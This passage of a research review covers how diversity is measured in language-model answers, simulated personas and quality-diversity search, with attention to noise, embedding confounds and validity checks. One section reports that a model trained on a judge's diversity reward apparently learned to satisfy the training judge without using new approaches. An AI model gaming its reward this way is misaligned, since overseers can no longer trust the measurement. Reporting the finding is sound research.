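Every method reduced the number of approaches the models used. With the larger model, all three diversity rewards led to lower coverage than rewarding correctness alone. With the smaller model, DQO and DIVER-ED were slightly ahead of GRPO, but this could be chance. Over three training runs, GRPO averaged 1.71, DQO 1.69 and DIVER-ED 1.75, with standard deviations of about 0.1.

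The DIVER methods did preserve the scores they were rewarding. To see how this was possible, Lee and colleagues split the textual diversity of DIVER-TD into two parts:

$$\mathrm{TD} = \alpha\,\mu_{\text{same}} + (1-\alpha)\,\mu_{\text{different}} ,$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of pairs that use the same approach, and each $\mu$ is the average textual distance within pairs of that kind. The score can rise because pairs of either kind become more different in wording, or because the mix of pairs changes. Between steps 25 and 100 of training, 80.6% of the rise came from greater distance between solutions with the same approach. The model was learning to write up the same methods in more ways. DIVER-ED showed a similar pattern, as its equations varied more within approaches but hardly changed across them.

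### Rewarding a judge's verdict

An obvious remedy is to reward the number of approaches directly, which Lee and colleagues tried with the 3-billion-parameter model. They used Qwen3.5-35B, an open model, as the judge during training because GPT-5.2 would have cost too much. The judge sorted the correct solutions to each problem into clusters by approach, and each solution in a cluster of size $n$ earned a bonus of $1/\sqrt{n}$. If all eight attempts at a problem are correct, the bonuses total about 2.8 when every attempt uses the same approach and 4 when the attempts split evenly between two. They also tried a smoothed version of this rule and a steeper one, $1/n$.

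Afterwards, both judges counted the approaches:

| Training | Accuracy | Coverage, judge used in training | Coverage, GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.2% | 2.03 | 2.30 |
| GRPO | 27.8% | 1.70 | 1.79 |
| Judge reward, $1/\sqrt{n}$ | 29.7% | 1.66 | 1.43 |
| Judge reward, smoothed | 29.4% | 1.79 | 1.50 |
| Judge reward, $1/n$ | 29.5% | 1.71 | 1.49 |

With the $1/\sqrt{n}$ reward, coverage fell by 18% according to the judge used in training and by 38% according to GPT-5.2. The smoothed version is more worrying, because it found more approaches than GRPO by the training judge's count but fewer by GPT-5.2's. The model had apparently learned to write solutions that shared a strategy but that the training judge would put in separate clusters. This resembles the sabotage in cooperative games, where agents also satisfied a diversity objective without learning a different way to act.

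Lee and colleagues limit their conclusions to mathematics problems with a single correct answer and to small and medium-sized models. They tested the judge reward on only one model size, and a larger model or a better judge might behave differently. They expect other fields, such as programming and scientific discovery, to need their own definitions of what counts as a different approach. They offer no training method that preserves a variety of approaches.

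### Why text scores can still agree with people

Embedding scores performed much better in *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Chen, Tong and colleagues, 2026). Groups of language-model agents discussed a topic and then wrote a research proposal. Five PhD students in AI compared sets of proposals from groups organised in different ways, without knowing which was which, and chose the set with the more diverse research ideas. The Vendi score matched the choice of the majority of students in 87% of cases, the average cosine distance in 81%, and a score based on each proposal's distance from the group's average in 82%.

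The difference in task probably explains part of the contrast with mathematics. Two proposals on one topic can differ in their hypothesis, method and the gap they aim to fill, and a new idea usually brings new vocabulary, whereas two correct proofs must reach the same conclusion and mention the same quantities. Chen and colleagues also made every proposal follow a fixed format (title, motivation, hypothesis and method), which removed much of the variation in layout that distorts an embedding. They warn that their findings may not apply to mathematical problem solving.

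The type of contrast matters too. The students compared whole sets from differently organised groups, and some of these sets differed a lot: groups of junior researchers working as equals had a Vendi score of 8.08, against 4.65 for groups of experts from different fields. Telling such sets apart is more like telling one mathematical approach from several, which the standard scores also did well, than telling two from three. Neither study included the other's task, so nobody has measured how much each factor contributes.

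Other comparisons with people suggest that text scores are better at ranking methods than at judging individual cases. *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025), which introduced DQO, had people and a language model compare DQO's answers with a baseline's on 18 prompts from four benchmarks. Both found DQO's answers more diverse overall, with average scores of 0.66 from the people and 0.67 from the model, where 0.5 would mean no difference. The paper calls the two sets of scores highly correlated, but the correlation across the 18 prompts is only about 0.4, so the model can be a poor guide to which prompts produced varied answers even though its average nearly matches people's.

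DQO did less well in *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026), where it came last of three methods for diversity when people rated sets of five stories for each of 30 prompts. A diversity score learned for the task matched people's ranking of the methods more closely than cosine distance did. The ratings may not have measured diversity alone, because people rated one method with weak stories as less diverse than the automatic score did. The paper suggests that people are reluctant to call a set diverse when its stories are bad.

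When a method makes a large difference to diversity, the choice of score may hardly matter. In *One Model, Many Modes*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) searched for sets of system prompts (standing instructions to a model) that would make its answers more varied. Diversity rose from 1.92 to 3.43 on a judge's scale from 1 to 5, and the method also did well on word-overlap and embedding scores.

### Length and style

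Embedding scores can also change for reasons unrelated to ideas, such as text length. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, re-examined Liu's earlier finding that conservative Reddit users had begun to write more alike after late 2022, when ChatGPT appeared. They cut each of 20,000 comments to its first 10, 20, 40, 80 and 150 words, which kept the writers and topics the same. The average similarity rose from 0.904 at 10 words to 0.968 at 150, an increase eight times as large as the change reported in the earlier study.

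Liu and Shu then replaced every comment in the data with a random one of similar length, which removed any information about who wrote it, when, and on what topic. The replacements reproduced 81% of the difference between conservative and liberal users. Conservative users' comments had been getting shorter until that trend stopped in 2022, and this had appeared in the analysis as a change in what people wrote. When Liu and Shu compared only comments of similar length, the difference disappeared.

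The effect of length depends on the embedding model. The original study used DeBERTa, which was not trained to judge sentence similarity. Of two models with such training, mpnet was almost unaffected by length, but BGE was affected even more than DeBERTa in absolute terms (0.452 to 0.612). If one agent writes 50-word answers and another writes 500-word answers, a difference in their diversity scores may therefore mostly reflect length.

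The embedding also determines which kind of variety a score measures. *emb-diversity* (2026) compares about 800 essays by people with about 800 by language models on the same topics. The average distance between essays was almost identical under an embedding designed to capture meaning (0.825 for people and 0.824 for models), but much larger for people under one designed to capture style (0.348 for people and 0.089 for models). Both results are reasonable, but a paper that reported only one would mislead readers about how varied the models' essays were.

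### How similar are different language models?

These weaknesses matter for a widely discussed claim that language models all give much the same answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts from real users. For 79% of model-prompt pairs, the average cosine similarity between the model's answers was above 0.8. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from one company wrote an identical motto for a social media page.

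As a reference point, Jiang and colleagues used pairs of answers to different prompts, which had a similarity of only 0.1 to 0.2. Schaeffer and colleagues object that any two sensible answers to the same prompt will be more similar than that. They instead used pairs of answers to the same prompt that express different ideas, such as "time is a river" and "time is a thief". These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them were above 0.8, depending on how different ideas were identified. Pairs in Jiang and colleagues' study were above 0.8 two to three times as often, so there is some real repetition of ideas, but much less than the original comparison suggests.

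Labels based on content also show repetition. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the 750 answers compared it to a river. Many other comparisons appeared, mostly because some models listed several metaphors. Among answers that gave only one, the effective number of comparisons was 1.86.

They also tested whether different instructions would increase variety. Telling the models to write as a poet with startling imagery increased the effective number of directions of variation in the embeddings from 44 to 120. The effective number of ideas, as labelled by a language model, rose from 3.3 to 4.0, which was not a statistically significant change. Among the answers the labeller could classify, the share with the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. But the labeller could not classify many of the new answers, so the true number of ideas is uncertain.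 *NoveltyBench* also found that asking for novelty increased variety only a little, as measured by its classifier.

Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026) supplied the missing comparison with people in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*. They gave 23 models 390 prompts in 13 languages. A public dataset already had about three human answers to each prompt. The average similarity was 0.857 between two answers from the same model, 0.750 between answers from different models and 0.657 between answers from different people. Answers therefore varied more across models than within one model, but less than across people.

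The study found the gap between a single model and different people with three embedding models and with a score that counts only shared runs of four characters. The models' answers were about four times as long as the human ones, but cutting all answers to 500 characters barely changed the gap, so length is unlikely to explain it. None of these scores separates similarity in ideas from a shared writing style, so the results don't show how much each contributes.

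Incoherent text can also look diverse. Of the 253 pairs of models, only eight were less similar than people were to each other. All eight included one of two very small models, whose answers in languages other than English often broke down into nonsense. A diversity score for language models therefore needs a check on quality, just as a measure of robot behaviour shouldn't count random movements as new behaviour.

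Mixing models may not add many ideas even in science. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) had language models propose new hypotheses based on published papers. The similarity between different models' hypotheses for the same paper averaged 0.64 in one set of papers and 0.70 in another, compared with 0.39 and 0.30 for hypotheses about different papers. For every paper, ten hypotheses from ten models were more diverse than ten from a single model, but only slightly.

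### Agents that vary their comments without replying to anyone

Variety can also be irrelevant to what the agents are supposed to do. *Interaction Theater* (Shekkizhar and Earle, 2026) studied three weeks of activity on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, with about 800,000 posts and 3.5 million comments. It measured how much each agent's comments varied by testing how well pairs of comments compressed together. By this score, 67.5% of the agents varied their comments a lot. But 65% of comments shared no more vocabulary with the post they appeared under than with random posts, and only 5% replied to another comment.

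The agents could have been discussing the posts in different words, so Shekkizhar and Earle repeated the analysis with embeddings. Only 29% of the comments that shared no content words with their post were meaningfully closer to it in embedding space than to random posts. A language-model judge also classified most of these comments as spam, off-topic or self-promotion. The judge is only a rough check, since a second model chose the same category as the judge for 66.5% of a sample of comments.

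The figure for how many agents vary their comments is also somewhat doubtful. Shekkizhar and Earle did not use compression to compare comments with posts because it gives almost the same distance between short texts whatever their topic. The typical comment has only 22 tokens (words or parts of words), so the same problem may have made each agent's own comments look more varied than they were.

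## Can simulated people be made to vary along chosen axes?

The agents on Moltbook varied in ways nobody had specified. People who simulate customers, voters or survey respondents usually want particular kinds of variation, such as different incomes or different views on immigration. They commonly give a language model a persona, a description of a person, and have it answer as that person would.

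A simulated population can serve two different goals. One is density matching, which means making each view as common in the simulation as in the real population. An opinion poll needs this. The other is support coverage, which means including every view people might hold, however rare. This suits someone testing a product, because a few unusual users can cause most of the failures.

Suppose 1% of a delivery company's customers can only order by landline. If 25 simulated customers match the real population, the chance that at least one needs a landline is $1 - 0.99^{25}$, or 22%. A population of 25 built for coverage should include such a person, but then 4% of the simulated customers would need a landline, instead of 1%. *Persona Generators* argues that coverage should come first, because one can resample a population that covers everything to match any distribution. Resampling requires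 knowing the real distribution, including how often views occur together.

### Matching answers without matching people

A simulation may match a population's totals on every question and still not contain realistic people. Suppose half of a population supports both of two policies and the other half supports neither. A simulation that answers each question for each person by tossing a coin gets both totals right, but half its people support exactly one policy, which nobody in the real population does.

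Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, therefore compare whole sets of 100 answers. Their respondent coverage gap is

$$\frac{d^{95}_{H \to G}}{d^{95}_{H \to H}} ,$$

where the top is the 95th percentile of the distances from each real person to the nearest simulated one, and the bottom is the same figure for the nearest other real person. A second sample of real people would score about 1. Six language models scored between 1.20 and 1.37 on two US surveys. All did worse than drawing each answer independently from the real totals, which scored 1.16 and 1.25, although that method had the advantage of using data from the people it was tested on.

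Measuring the top distance in reverse, from simulated people to real ones, distinguishes two kinds of failure. On one survey, Llama-3.3-70B had a reversed ratio of 0.72, so its simulated people were close to some real people but left others out. On the other survey, Qwen3.5-9B had a reversed ratio of 1.21 because some of its simulated people combined answers in ways unlike anyone in the sample.

One cause of poor coverage is that models follow a persona too closely. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, built 14,000 simulated people, each from the attributes of one respondent to a European survey, and compared their answers to 15 questions about attitudes with the respondents' own. The persona accounted for 2.4 to 3.2 times as much variation in the simulated answers as in the real ones. The simulated answers varied in about five effective dimensions, compared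 with nearly ten for the real answers. Asking the same persona again added only 12% of the variation that the persona leaves unexplained in real people.

In *Mitigating Identity Essentialism in LLM Agents with Longitudinal Life Trajectories*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared three socioeconomic groups and found that members of simulated groups are also too similar to one another, while the groups are too far apart. They then gave each agent a record of one person's life events and trained a small add-on to the model for each agent. In a test with 100 respondents, this brought the variation within groups 25% to 37% closer to that of real people than a fixed profile did, depending on the model.

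### From a topic to 25 people

*Persona Generators* aims for coverage, and leaves both the choice of axes and the writing of personas to language models:

1. **Write a questionnaire.** From a short description of a topic, Gemini 2.5 Pro writes a longer context, two or three axes, and statements to agree or disagree with on a five-point scale. For a questionnaire about AI taking over office work in 2035, the axes were how threatening and how promising a person finds this.
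2. **Place the people.** The generator, a short program, has a smaller model (Gemma 3 27B) outline 25 people and decide where each one stands on every axis.
3. **Fill in the details.** The model expands all the outlines into full personas in parallel.
4. **Ask the questions.** The model plays each persona by considering what kind of situation this is, what kind of person the persona is, and what such a person would do. The simulation clears the persona's memory after each question.
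5. **Turn answers into points.** The average answer on each axis gives the persona's position. Someone who answers 5, 4, 5 and 4 to four statements about the threat, and 2 to a reassuring one that counts in reverse as 4, gets 4.4.
6. **Improve the generator.** AlphaEvolve, the evolutionary search system mentioned earlier, has Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite the generator's code, scores the populations it produces, and builds on the best versions for 500 iterations.

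Because the search improves the program and not the individual personas, the finished generator can be used on new topics. The search took about 25 million calls to the smaller model, but creating a new population afterwards takes little compute.

The search used six scores because a population can do well on any one of them while being poor in other respects:

| Score | Weakness on its own |
|---|---|
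| Coverage: share of the space within a set distance of some persona | duplicates cost nothing if the rest of the population fills the space |
| Volume of the convex hull | a few extreme people can enclose an empty middle |
| Mean distance between personas | rewards crowding at the extremes |
| Smallest distance between two personas | depends on a single pair |
| Dispersion: size of the largest gap | depends on a single gap |
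| Divergence from an even spread | unreliable with only 25 people |

Coverage here is based on a distance rather than on cells, and the distance is set so that 25 evenly spread points would cover 99% of the space. AlphaEvolve ran ten separate searches and kept the best generator for each score in each search, up to 60 at a time. This also preserved different approaches. The generators with the best average score, the best coverage and the largest hull each wrote personas in a different style.

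Many of the best generators used a formula to choose evenly spread positions, then had the model describe a person at each one. This avoids relying on the model to think of varied people, which it does badly. However, all six scores are calculated from the same two or three numbers per persona. Two people who fear AI equally, one because it might take their job and the other because it might harm democracy, could therefore count as duplicates on all six.

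### Tests on new topics, real answers and products

The model wrote 50 questionnaires. The search used 30 for training and 10 for validation, and held out 10 for testing. The test questionnaires included topics such as the Salem witch trials and climate anxiety in Australia. On these, the best evolved generator covered 82% of the space, compared with 73% for the best of four alternatives. The generator still received the names of the new axes, but not the questions. The result comes from a single evolutionary run, so it is unclear how much another run would differ.

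Personas chosen for variety might be absurd, so three language models, but no people, judged whether 1,000 of them were realistic. The models rated 93.0%, 97.7% and 99.2% of the personas as realistic. The few they rejected were only mildly odd, such as a medical student with the financial skills of a hedge fund manager.

A better test compared 100 personas from each method with 1,000 real people on a Big Five questionnaire, which measures five broad personality traits. One measure was the share of personas that fell within the range of the real answers, and another was the share of the real distribution that the personas covered.

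Two further tests used imaginary products. PlateMate charges $140 a week for meals delivered at fixed times, and MoveMate plans a move to London. In each test, 25 personas reacted to the product's default plan, and a language model collected their objections. Each method's score is the share it found of all the distinct problems that the methods found between them, averaged over ten repetitions.

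| Method | Within human range | Human answers covered | PlateMate problems | MoveMate problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved generator | 98.0% | 62.9% | 76.9% | 78.9% |
| Generator rewritten once by a coding agent | 100% | 54.1% | 73.8% | 73.7% |
| Personas based on US demographics | 100% | 51.5% | 70.5% | 53.5% |
| Personas with invented life histories | 100% | 44.0% | 61.7% | 68.9% |
| Name only | 100% | 28.1% | 15.7% | 46.9% |
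| Held-out real people | | 91.1% | | |

The name-only method gives the model only a name, such as John. These personas all fall within the human range, but together they cover only 28.1% of it because the model keeps producing much the same agreeable person. Checking that each simulated person is plausible therefore reveals very little about diversity. In the PlateMate test, the name-only personas had the highest plausibility rating (4.96 out of 5) but found the fewest problems.

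The evolved generator covered much more, but still far less than the 91.1% that another group of real people covered. It also matched the density of the real answers better than the personas based on US demographics did, even though it was not designed to. This is probably because the other populations were so bunched together that almost any spreading helped. Improving coverage should eventually conflict with matching density, since the generator is meant to produce an even spread and real personality scores tend to cluster around the middle.

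In the product tests, the evolved generator's personas raised problems such as too little space in a shared fridge or a visa timetable that clashes with school enrolment. The generator's lead over the coding agent's version was small, within the margin of error for PlateMate and just under two standard errors for MoveMate. The score counts only problems that at least one of the five methods found, so 78.9% is not the share of real customers' objections that the personas found.

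### The axes and the answers

The model that wrote the questionnaires also chose the axes. If it picks diet and budget for a delivery app, including someone who can't use a smartphone does not in itself raise the scores. Its choices were also shaped by the four established questionnaires it learned from, one of which was the Big Five questionnaire later used for testing. The search never used the real answers, but it did use questionnaires modelled partly on that one.

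A more serious problem is that the personas can contain the answers. One persona in the job-loss example includes the statement that the man's "AGI Threat Appraisal is sky-high at 0.91", and others also include their scores. To answer a question about how threatened this man feels, the model only has to turn 0.91 into "strongly agree". One of the instructions for rewriting the generator called for specific opinions "to ensure they are measurable by questionnaire". Suchecki and Florès found that the part of a persona closest in meaning to a question tends to dominate the answer, which makes this shortcut more likely to work. High coverage of a questionnaire may therefore mainly show that the model can convert the scores it is given into matching answers.

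Questionnaire answers are also only stated preferences, and a persona can change what a model says about itself without changing what it does. In *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025), models told to be agreeable rated themselves as much more agreeable (an effect of 3.95) but were not significantly more likely to give in to a user who disagreed with them (0.03). Across personality traits and tasks, only about 24% of the links between self-reports and behaviour were significant, and barely half of those went in the direction found in people. The models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which are now old, and one model, Qwen3 235B, did show the links found in people significantly more often than chance. But *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) lists several later studies that also found a gap between self-reports and behaviour.

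*Persona Generators* tests behaviour in free text by having personas tell jokes and argue after a car crash. Personas from the alternatives repeated jokes about skeletons and atoms, and stayed polite as drivers even when a distracted driver had badly damaged their car. With the evolved generator, one pair of drivers argued until they called the police, while another pair comforted each other. Embedding scores also favoured the evolved generator, but the paper calls such scores noisy. The examples suggest that the personas affect behaviour, but they don't show how much of the range of human behaviour the personas cover.

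### How much detail does a persona need?

The best generators wrote personas with beliefs, habits of reasoning and examples of behaviour. Yao found that whether more detail increases diversity depends on the kind of detail. In the experiment, seven models answered 100 open-ended questions from real users, using personas at different levels of detail. A language model first extracted the opinions from each answer, so that greetings and small talk wouldn't count as variety.

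These are the average distances between opinions when each persona answered once, averaged here over the seven models:

| Persona | Mean distance |
|---|---|
| None | 0.599 |
| Occupation, in one sentence | 0.659 |
| Plus name, age, race, gender and location | 0.652 |
| Plus education, income, religion and politics | 0.655 |
| Plus a life story with values and concerns | 0.672 |

The occupation alone gave about four fifths of the total gain. Adding basic demographic details reduced diversity on three of the models. People who compared 42 pairs of answers also judged the occupation-only version broader more often (38.1% against 28.6%), but the difference was not significant. Telling the model to consider diverse perspectives, or sampling more randomly, had almost no effect.

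This is consistent with the evolved generators' success, because their details describe what a person thinks about the topic, whereas age and location may only suggest a stereotype. The number of different people also mattered more than the detail about each. When Yao split 20 personas into four groups, 59% to 82% of the opinion types in one group had no close match in another.

Yao also compared asking each persona follow-up questions alone with having five personas hold a group discussion. Averaged over the models, 79% of the types of opinion from one method had no close match in the other, compared with 29% for two random halves of the same set. Combining the methods therefore seems better than choosing one. However, the 29% baseline may be too low, because it comes from answers without personas, and random halves of a more varied set would probably match less often.

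The scores measure only which opinions appear, not how common they are among real people, and Yao warns that they could reward implausible or irrelevant opinions. The choice of score can also hide an effect. In *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations* (Sarangi, Puelma Touzel and colleagues, 2026), giving agents on a simulated social network richer personas made their stances and survey answers more varied, but not the vocabulary of their posts.

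### Recording every possible response

In simple games, researchers can measure what agents do without relying on their answers or on embeddings. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, had three models write strategies for social dilemmas, in which selfish choices harm the group. The chosen axis was attitude. Half the prompts asked for a collective strategy and half for a selfish one, with four synonyms for each. Each model first described the strategy in words, then turned it into code.

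In one of the games, four players each decide whether to contribute to a shared fund. Each contribution gives every player 0.5, including the contributor, while a player who keeps the money gets 1. Everyone earns 2 per round if all contribute and 1 if nobody does, but each player always earns more by not contributing.

Players see only how many others contributed in the last round. With three opponents there are four possibilities per round, so the number of histories a strategy can face over seven rounds is

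$$1 + 4 + 4^2 + \dots + 4^6 = 5{,}461 .$$

Willis and colleagues ran each strategy 30 times against every history and recorded how often it cooperated. The resulting list of 5,461 numbers is its behavioural fingerprint. They collected 512 strategies for each model and attitude in each of three games. These are the results for the shared fund, where a mean distance of 1 is what one would expect from random fingerprints:

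| Model | Cooperation, collective | Cooperation, selfish | Mean distance, collective | Mean distance, selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68% | 8% | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 39% | 14% | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 67% | 9% | 1.3 | 0.8 |

The instruction clearly changed behaviour, unlike the agreeable personas in *The Personality Illusion*. One likely reason is that "selfish" describes fairly directly how to play this game, whereas "agreeable" has to carry over to a different task. The same instruction also produced different strategies across models. Gemini's typical collective strategy cooperated only if all three opponents had just cooperated, while Claude's and GPT's required roughly one.

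As with the pairs of clones, the mean distance can be high even when a set contains only two behaviours. A large set split evenly between strategies that always cooperate and strategies that never do would have a mean distance of about 1.2. Willis and colleagues therefore also report the effective number of dimensions in which the fingerprints vary. This number would be 1 for that set, but was between 3.1 and 4.5 for the collective strategies. Across all the games, the main dimension was roughly how often a strategy cooperates. The second was whether it responds to cooperation by cooperating or by taking advantage of it.

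Even when a measure includes every possible history, it involves a choice about how much each round counts. Three quarters of the 5,461 histories lead to the seventh and final round, so the fingerprint mostly reflects how a strategy ends the game. Gemini's selfish strategies cooperated far more than the other models' in every round except the last, yet their average position on the main dimension was similar to that of the others. Giving each round equal weight would have separated Gemini's strategies more from the rest.

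The method is also hard to extend. The games that Willis and colleagues used to study groups lasted 20 rounds, which would mean about 367 billion histories for four players. The possible histories of an argument after a car crash can't be fully listed, so testing simulated people this way would require situations with only a few possible actions, such as accepting or refusing an offer.

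## How can one check that measured diversity is real?

Willis and colleagues ran each strategy 30 times against every history it could face. Most researchers see only a small sample of what their agents do, often a single run of each agent. They can check a diversity score based on such a sample as they would check any other measurement.

Zhao, Andrews and colleagues (2024) make this case for training data in *Position*. They take two standards from the social sciences. A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives consistent results, and has construct validity if it tracks the concept it is named for. They reviewed 135 image and text datasets whose creators presented them as more diverse. Only 56.3% came with details of quality control. For 48.5%, the creators reported how well a model performed on the data, but a model can do better for reasons other than diversity, such as learning a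 shortcut.

A valid diversity score should agree with other measurements of the same kind of diversity (convergent validity) and should not vary with unrelated properties (discriminant validity). The embedding scores that rose with text length lacked discriminant validity.

Zhao and colleagues examine Segment Anything, a set of 11 million photographs whose creators describe it as geographically diverse. The creators inferred each photo's country from place names in its caption, using a program that might confuse the US state of Georgia with the country. Even a perfect list of countries would not show that the objects in the photos vary, so Zhao and colleagues recommend comparing the objects across regions. Similarly, a list of varied personas does not show that the agents given them behave differently.

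Neither standard helps without a definition of "diverse". *Dataset Diversity Metrics and Impact on Classification Models* (2026) notes that papers on dataset diversity often leave the definition unclear.

### How noise creates false diversity

The same agent can get different measure values from one run to the next, because a sensor is inaccurate, a robot starts in a slightly different position or a language model samples different words. Suppose that a single policy has a true measure value of 0.5, and that each evaluation adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The axis runs from 0 to 1 and has ten cells of width 0.1. If we evaluate this one policy 1,000 times and treat each result as a new agent, the cells fill as follows:

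| Cells | Chance that one run lands in a given cell | Chance that 1,000 runs fill it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4–0.5 and 0.5–0.6 | 34% | 100% |
| 0.3–0.4 and 0.6–0.7 | 14% | 100% |
| 0.2–0.3 and 0.7–0.8 | 2.1% | 100% |
| 0.1–0.2 and 0.8–0.9 | 0.13% | 73% |
| 0–0.1 and 0.9–1 | 0.003% | 3% |

Adding up the last column, with two cells per row, gives an expected 7.5 filled cells. A population with no diversity therefore has about 75% coverage.

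This false result is also very repeatable. A rerun of the whole experiment will nearly always fill between six and eight cells, so getting the same coverage twice is weak evidence of reliability. It is more useful to check whether each agent lands in the same cell both times.

Noise raises the quality values too, because MAP-Elites keeps the best result in each cell. The two middle cells each receive about 340 runs. If the quality measurements have their own independent noise, the highest of 340 overstates the policy's true quality by about 2.9 standard deviations on average. Once that result is in the archive, an accurate measurement of a better policy may not replace it.

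Measurement error can also make real diversity disappear. *Extract-QD Framework* (Flageat, Huber and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a legged robot whose sensor wrongly records a four-legged gait as a three-legged one. If the four-legged gait is faster, it replaces the genuine three-legged gaits, and the user ends up with none.

An ordinary archive favours erratic policies, because an erratic policy lands in many cells and so has many chances to enter the archive and be copied. Flageat, Janmohamed and colleagues (2024) warn in *Exploring the Performance-Reproducibility Trade-off in Quality-Diversity* that the archive can then collapse into a few similar agents spread over many cells. They also describe a controller that makes a robot walk only 1% of the time. If the search evaluates 100 near-copies of it once each, the chance that at least one walks is 63%.

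### Re-evaluation and corrected archives

The remedy is to run the agents again after the search has finished. Researchers call the original archive "illusory" and build a corrected one from it:

1. Run every agent in the archive many more times.
2. Take the average or median of its quality and of each measure.
3. Start an empty archive and put each agent in the cell that matches its new values.
4. If several agents fall in one cell, keep the best.
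5. Calculate coverage and the QD-score again.

In the worked example, taking the median of 512 further runs reduces the typical error from 0.1 to about 0.006. The seven or eight copies then all have values very close to 0.5. They still fill two cells because 0.5 is exactly on the border between them, which makes the corrected coverage 20%. If the true value were 0.55, they would fill only one cell.

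In *Uncertain Quality-Diversity*, Flageat and Cully (2023) compared re-evaluation counts from 16 to 16,384 and found that the error levelled off at about 512. Earlier studies had mostly used 50. They also point out that the average or median of each measure may describe something the agent never does. For example, a robot that ends up on the far left half the time and on the far right the other half has an average position in the middle.

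Corrections for noise can be very large. *Fast and stable MAP-Elites in noisy domains using deep grids* (Flageat and Cully, 2020) added noise to a mathematical test function, a simulated arm and a six-legged robot, each with a grid of about 10,000 cells. Re-evaluating each agent 50 times showed that fewer than 20% of those MAP-Elites had kept were in their correct cells. Fine grids are especially prone to this error. If there are two measures and the noise on each is as large as a cell is wide, a single run puts an agent in its correct cell only about 14% of the time.

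Deep-Grid, their proposed method, misplaced only about 20% of cells. It keeps up to 50 agents in each cell, and each newcomer replaces one at random, so an agent with a lucky result doesn't stay forever. However, they judged each cell by repeatedly sampling from its agents. The result shows that the group in a cell is stable, but a user who wants to take out one agent and rely on it needs stronger evidence.

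The same experiments show that re-testing quality alone is not enough. One method re-tested its agents' quality but left each agent in the cell where it was first placed. It did even worse than ordinary MAP-Elites, because good agents in the wrong cells became almost impossible to displace.

Later studies used noise that affects some policies more than others. Flageat, Chalumeau and Cully (2022), in *Empirical analysis of PGA-MAP-Elites for Neuroevolution in Uncertain Domains*, varied the starting positions of robots' joints and defined the loss as

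$$\text{QD-score loss} = \frac{\text{original QD-score} - \text{corrected QD-score}}{\text{original QD-score}} .$$

Re-evaluation lowered every algorithm's scores, and on three of the four tasks only Deep-Grid lost as much as MAP-Elites. PGA-MAP-Elites, which also uses gradients to improve its agents, had smaller losses. Its best agent lost less than 20% of its measured performance on every task, and less than 5% on two.

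These losses are partly avoidable. Grillotti, Flageat and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Bet on Luck Alone*, take a finished archive and adjust each agent so that it lands in its own cell more often, then use the improved agents to fill neighbouring empty cells. They report that this raises an archive's quality and coverage by at least 50%, but it needs about ten times as many evaluations as other methods. Flageat, Huber and colleagues have a method that needs fewer evaluations. It uses a quarter of each round's evaluations to re-test agents already in the archive. When they added this to PGA-MAP-Elites, the corrected QD-score rose on all three running tasks they tried, without increasing the total number of evaluations.

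For agents without an archive, a simple ratio serves the same purpose. If the agents' true values have variance $\sigma^2_{\text{agents}}$, and each value is an average over $n$ runs with noise of variance $\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}$, the reliability of the values is

$$R = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{agents}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{agents}} + \sigma^2_{\text{noise}}/n} .$$

When the variance between agents equals the variance between runs of the same agent, one run per agent gives a reliability of 0.5, and ten runs give 0.91. If the agents are all copies of a single policy, the reliability is zero for any number of runs.

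### Clones and random agents as controls

A diversity score of 75% is hard to interpret without knowing what a population without diversity would score. Clones provide this baseline if they go through the same procedure, with the same number of evaluations and the same selection of the best. For language models, the equivalent is to sample the same model repeatedly with the same prompt. In Yao's experiment, the mean distance for answers without a persona was about nine tenths of that for answers from personas with an occupation.

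Random agents test whether a measure is so easy to satisfy that variety on it requires no skill. Flageat and Cully (2023) tested a version of MAP-Elites that generated new random policies in every round instead of copying and mutating good ones. On a two-legged walker, its corrected QD-score was higher than that of standard MAP-Elites ($p < 0.01$). They explain that MAP-Elites keeps evaluating near-copies of the same policies until one gets a lucky result. Without the correction and the random control, a reader could easily have mistaken these lucky results for progress.

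In a simulator, one can also switch off the noise. Flageat, Chalumeau and Cully did this by starting every joint at zero. The ranking of the methods stayed much the same, but on the four-legged robot every algorithm got a lower QD-score without noise than with it. The researchers suggest that random starting positions help the search to explore. Lucky results may also have raised the scores with noise, since the scores in this comparison were uncorrected. *Benchmark tasks for Quality-Diversity applied to Uncertain domains* (Flageat, Grillotti and Cully, 2023) offers eight simple tasks in which the experimenter sets where the noise enters and how it is distributed, so that one can study each kind of noise separately.

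The opposite control is a set known to have high diversity. *emb-diversity* describes such a test on text. The researchers sampled 1,000 lines of news, then mixed in lines from other sources, such as scientific abstracts and YouTube, while keeping the total at 1,000. The Vendi score and the mean distance rose with every added source. The test is a useful minimum requirement, but it is fairly easy to pass because each new source was also more varied internally than the one before.

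### What the other checks can rule out

Controls help with noise and with measures that are too easy. The remaining checks deal with other explanations for a high score:

| Check | What it can rule out | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Re-evaluation | lucky or misplaced agents | consistent differences that don't matter |
| Clones | a high score from noise alone | the same |
| Random agents | variety that needs no skill | skilled agents that differ trivially |
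| Several training seeds | one fortunate training run | a flaw that affects every run |
| Held-out measure | agents that exploit the training measure | a blind spot that both measures share |
| People's judgements | differences that nobody would recognise | differences people can't see |
| New environments or partners | differences tied to one test | differences that the new tests don't call for |

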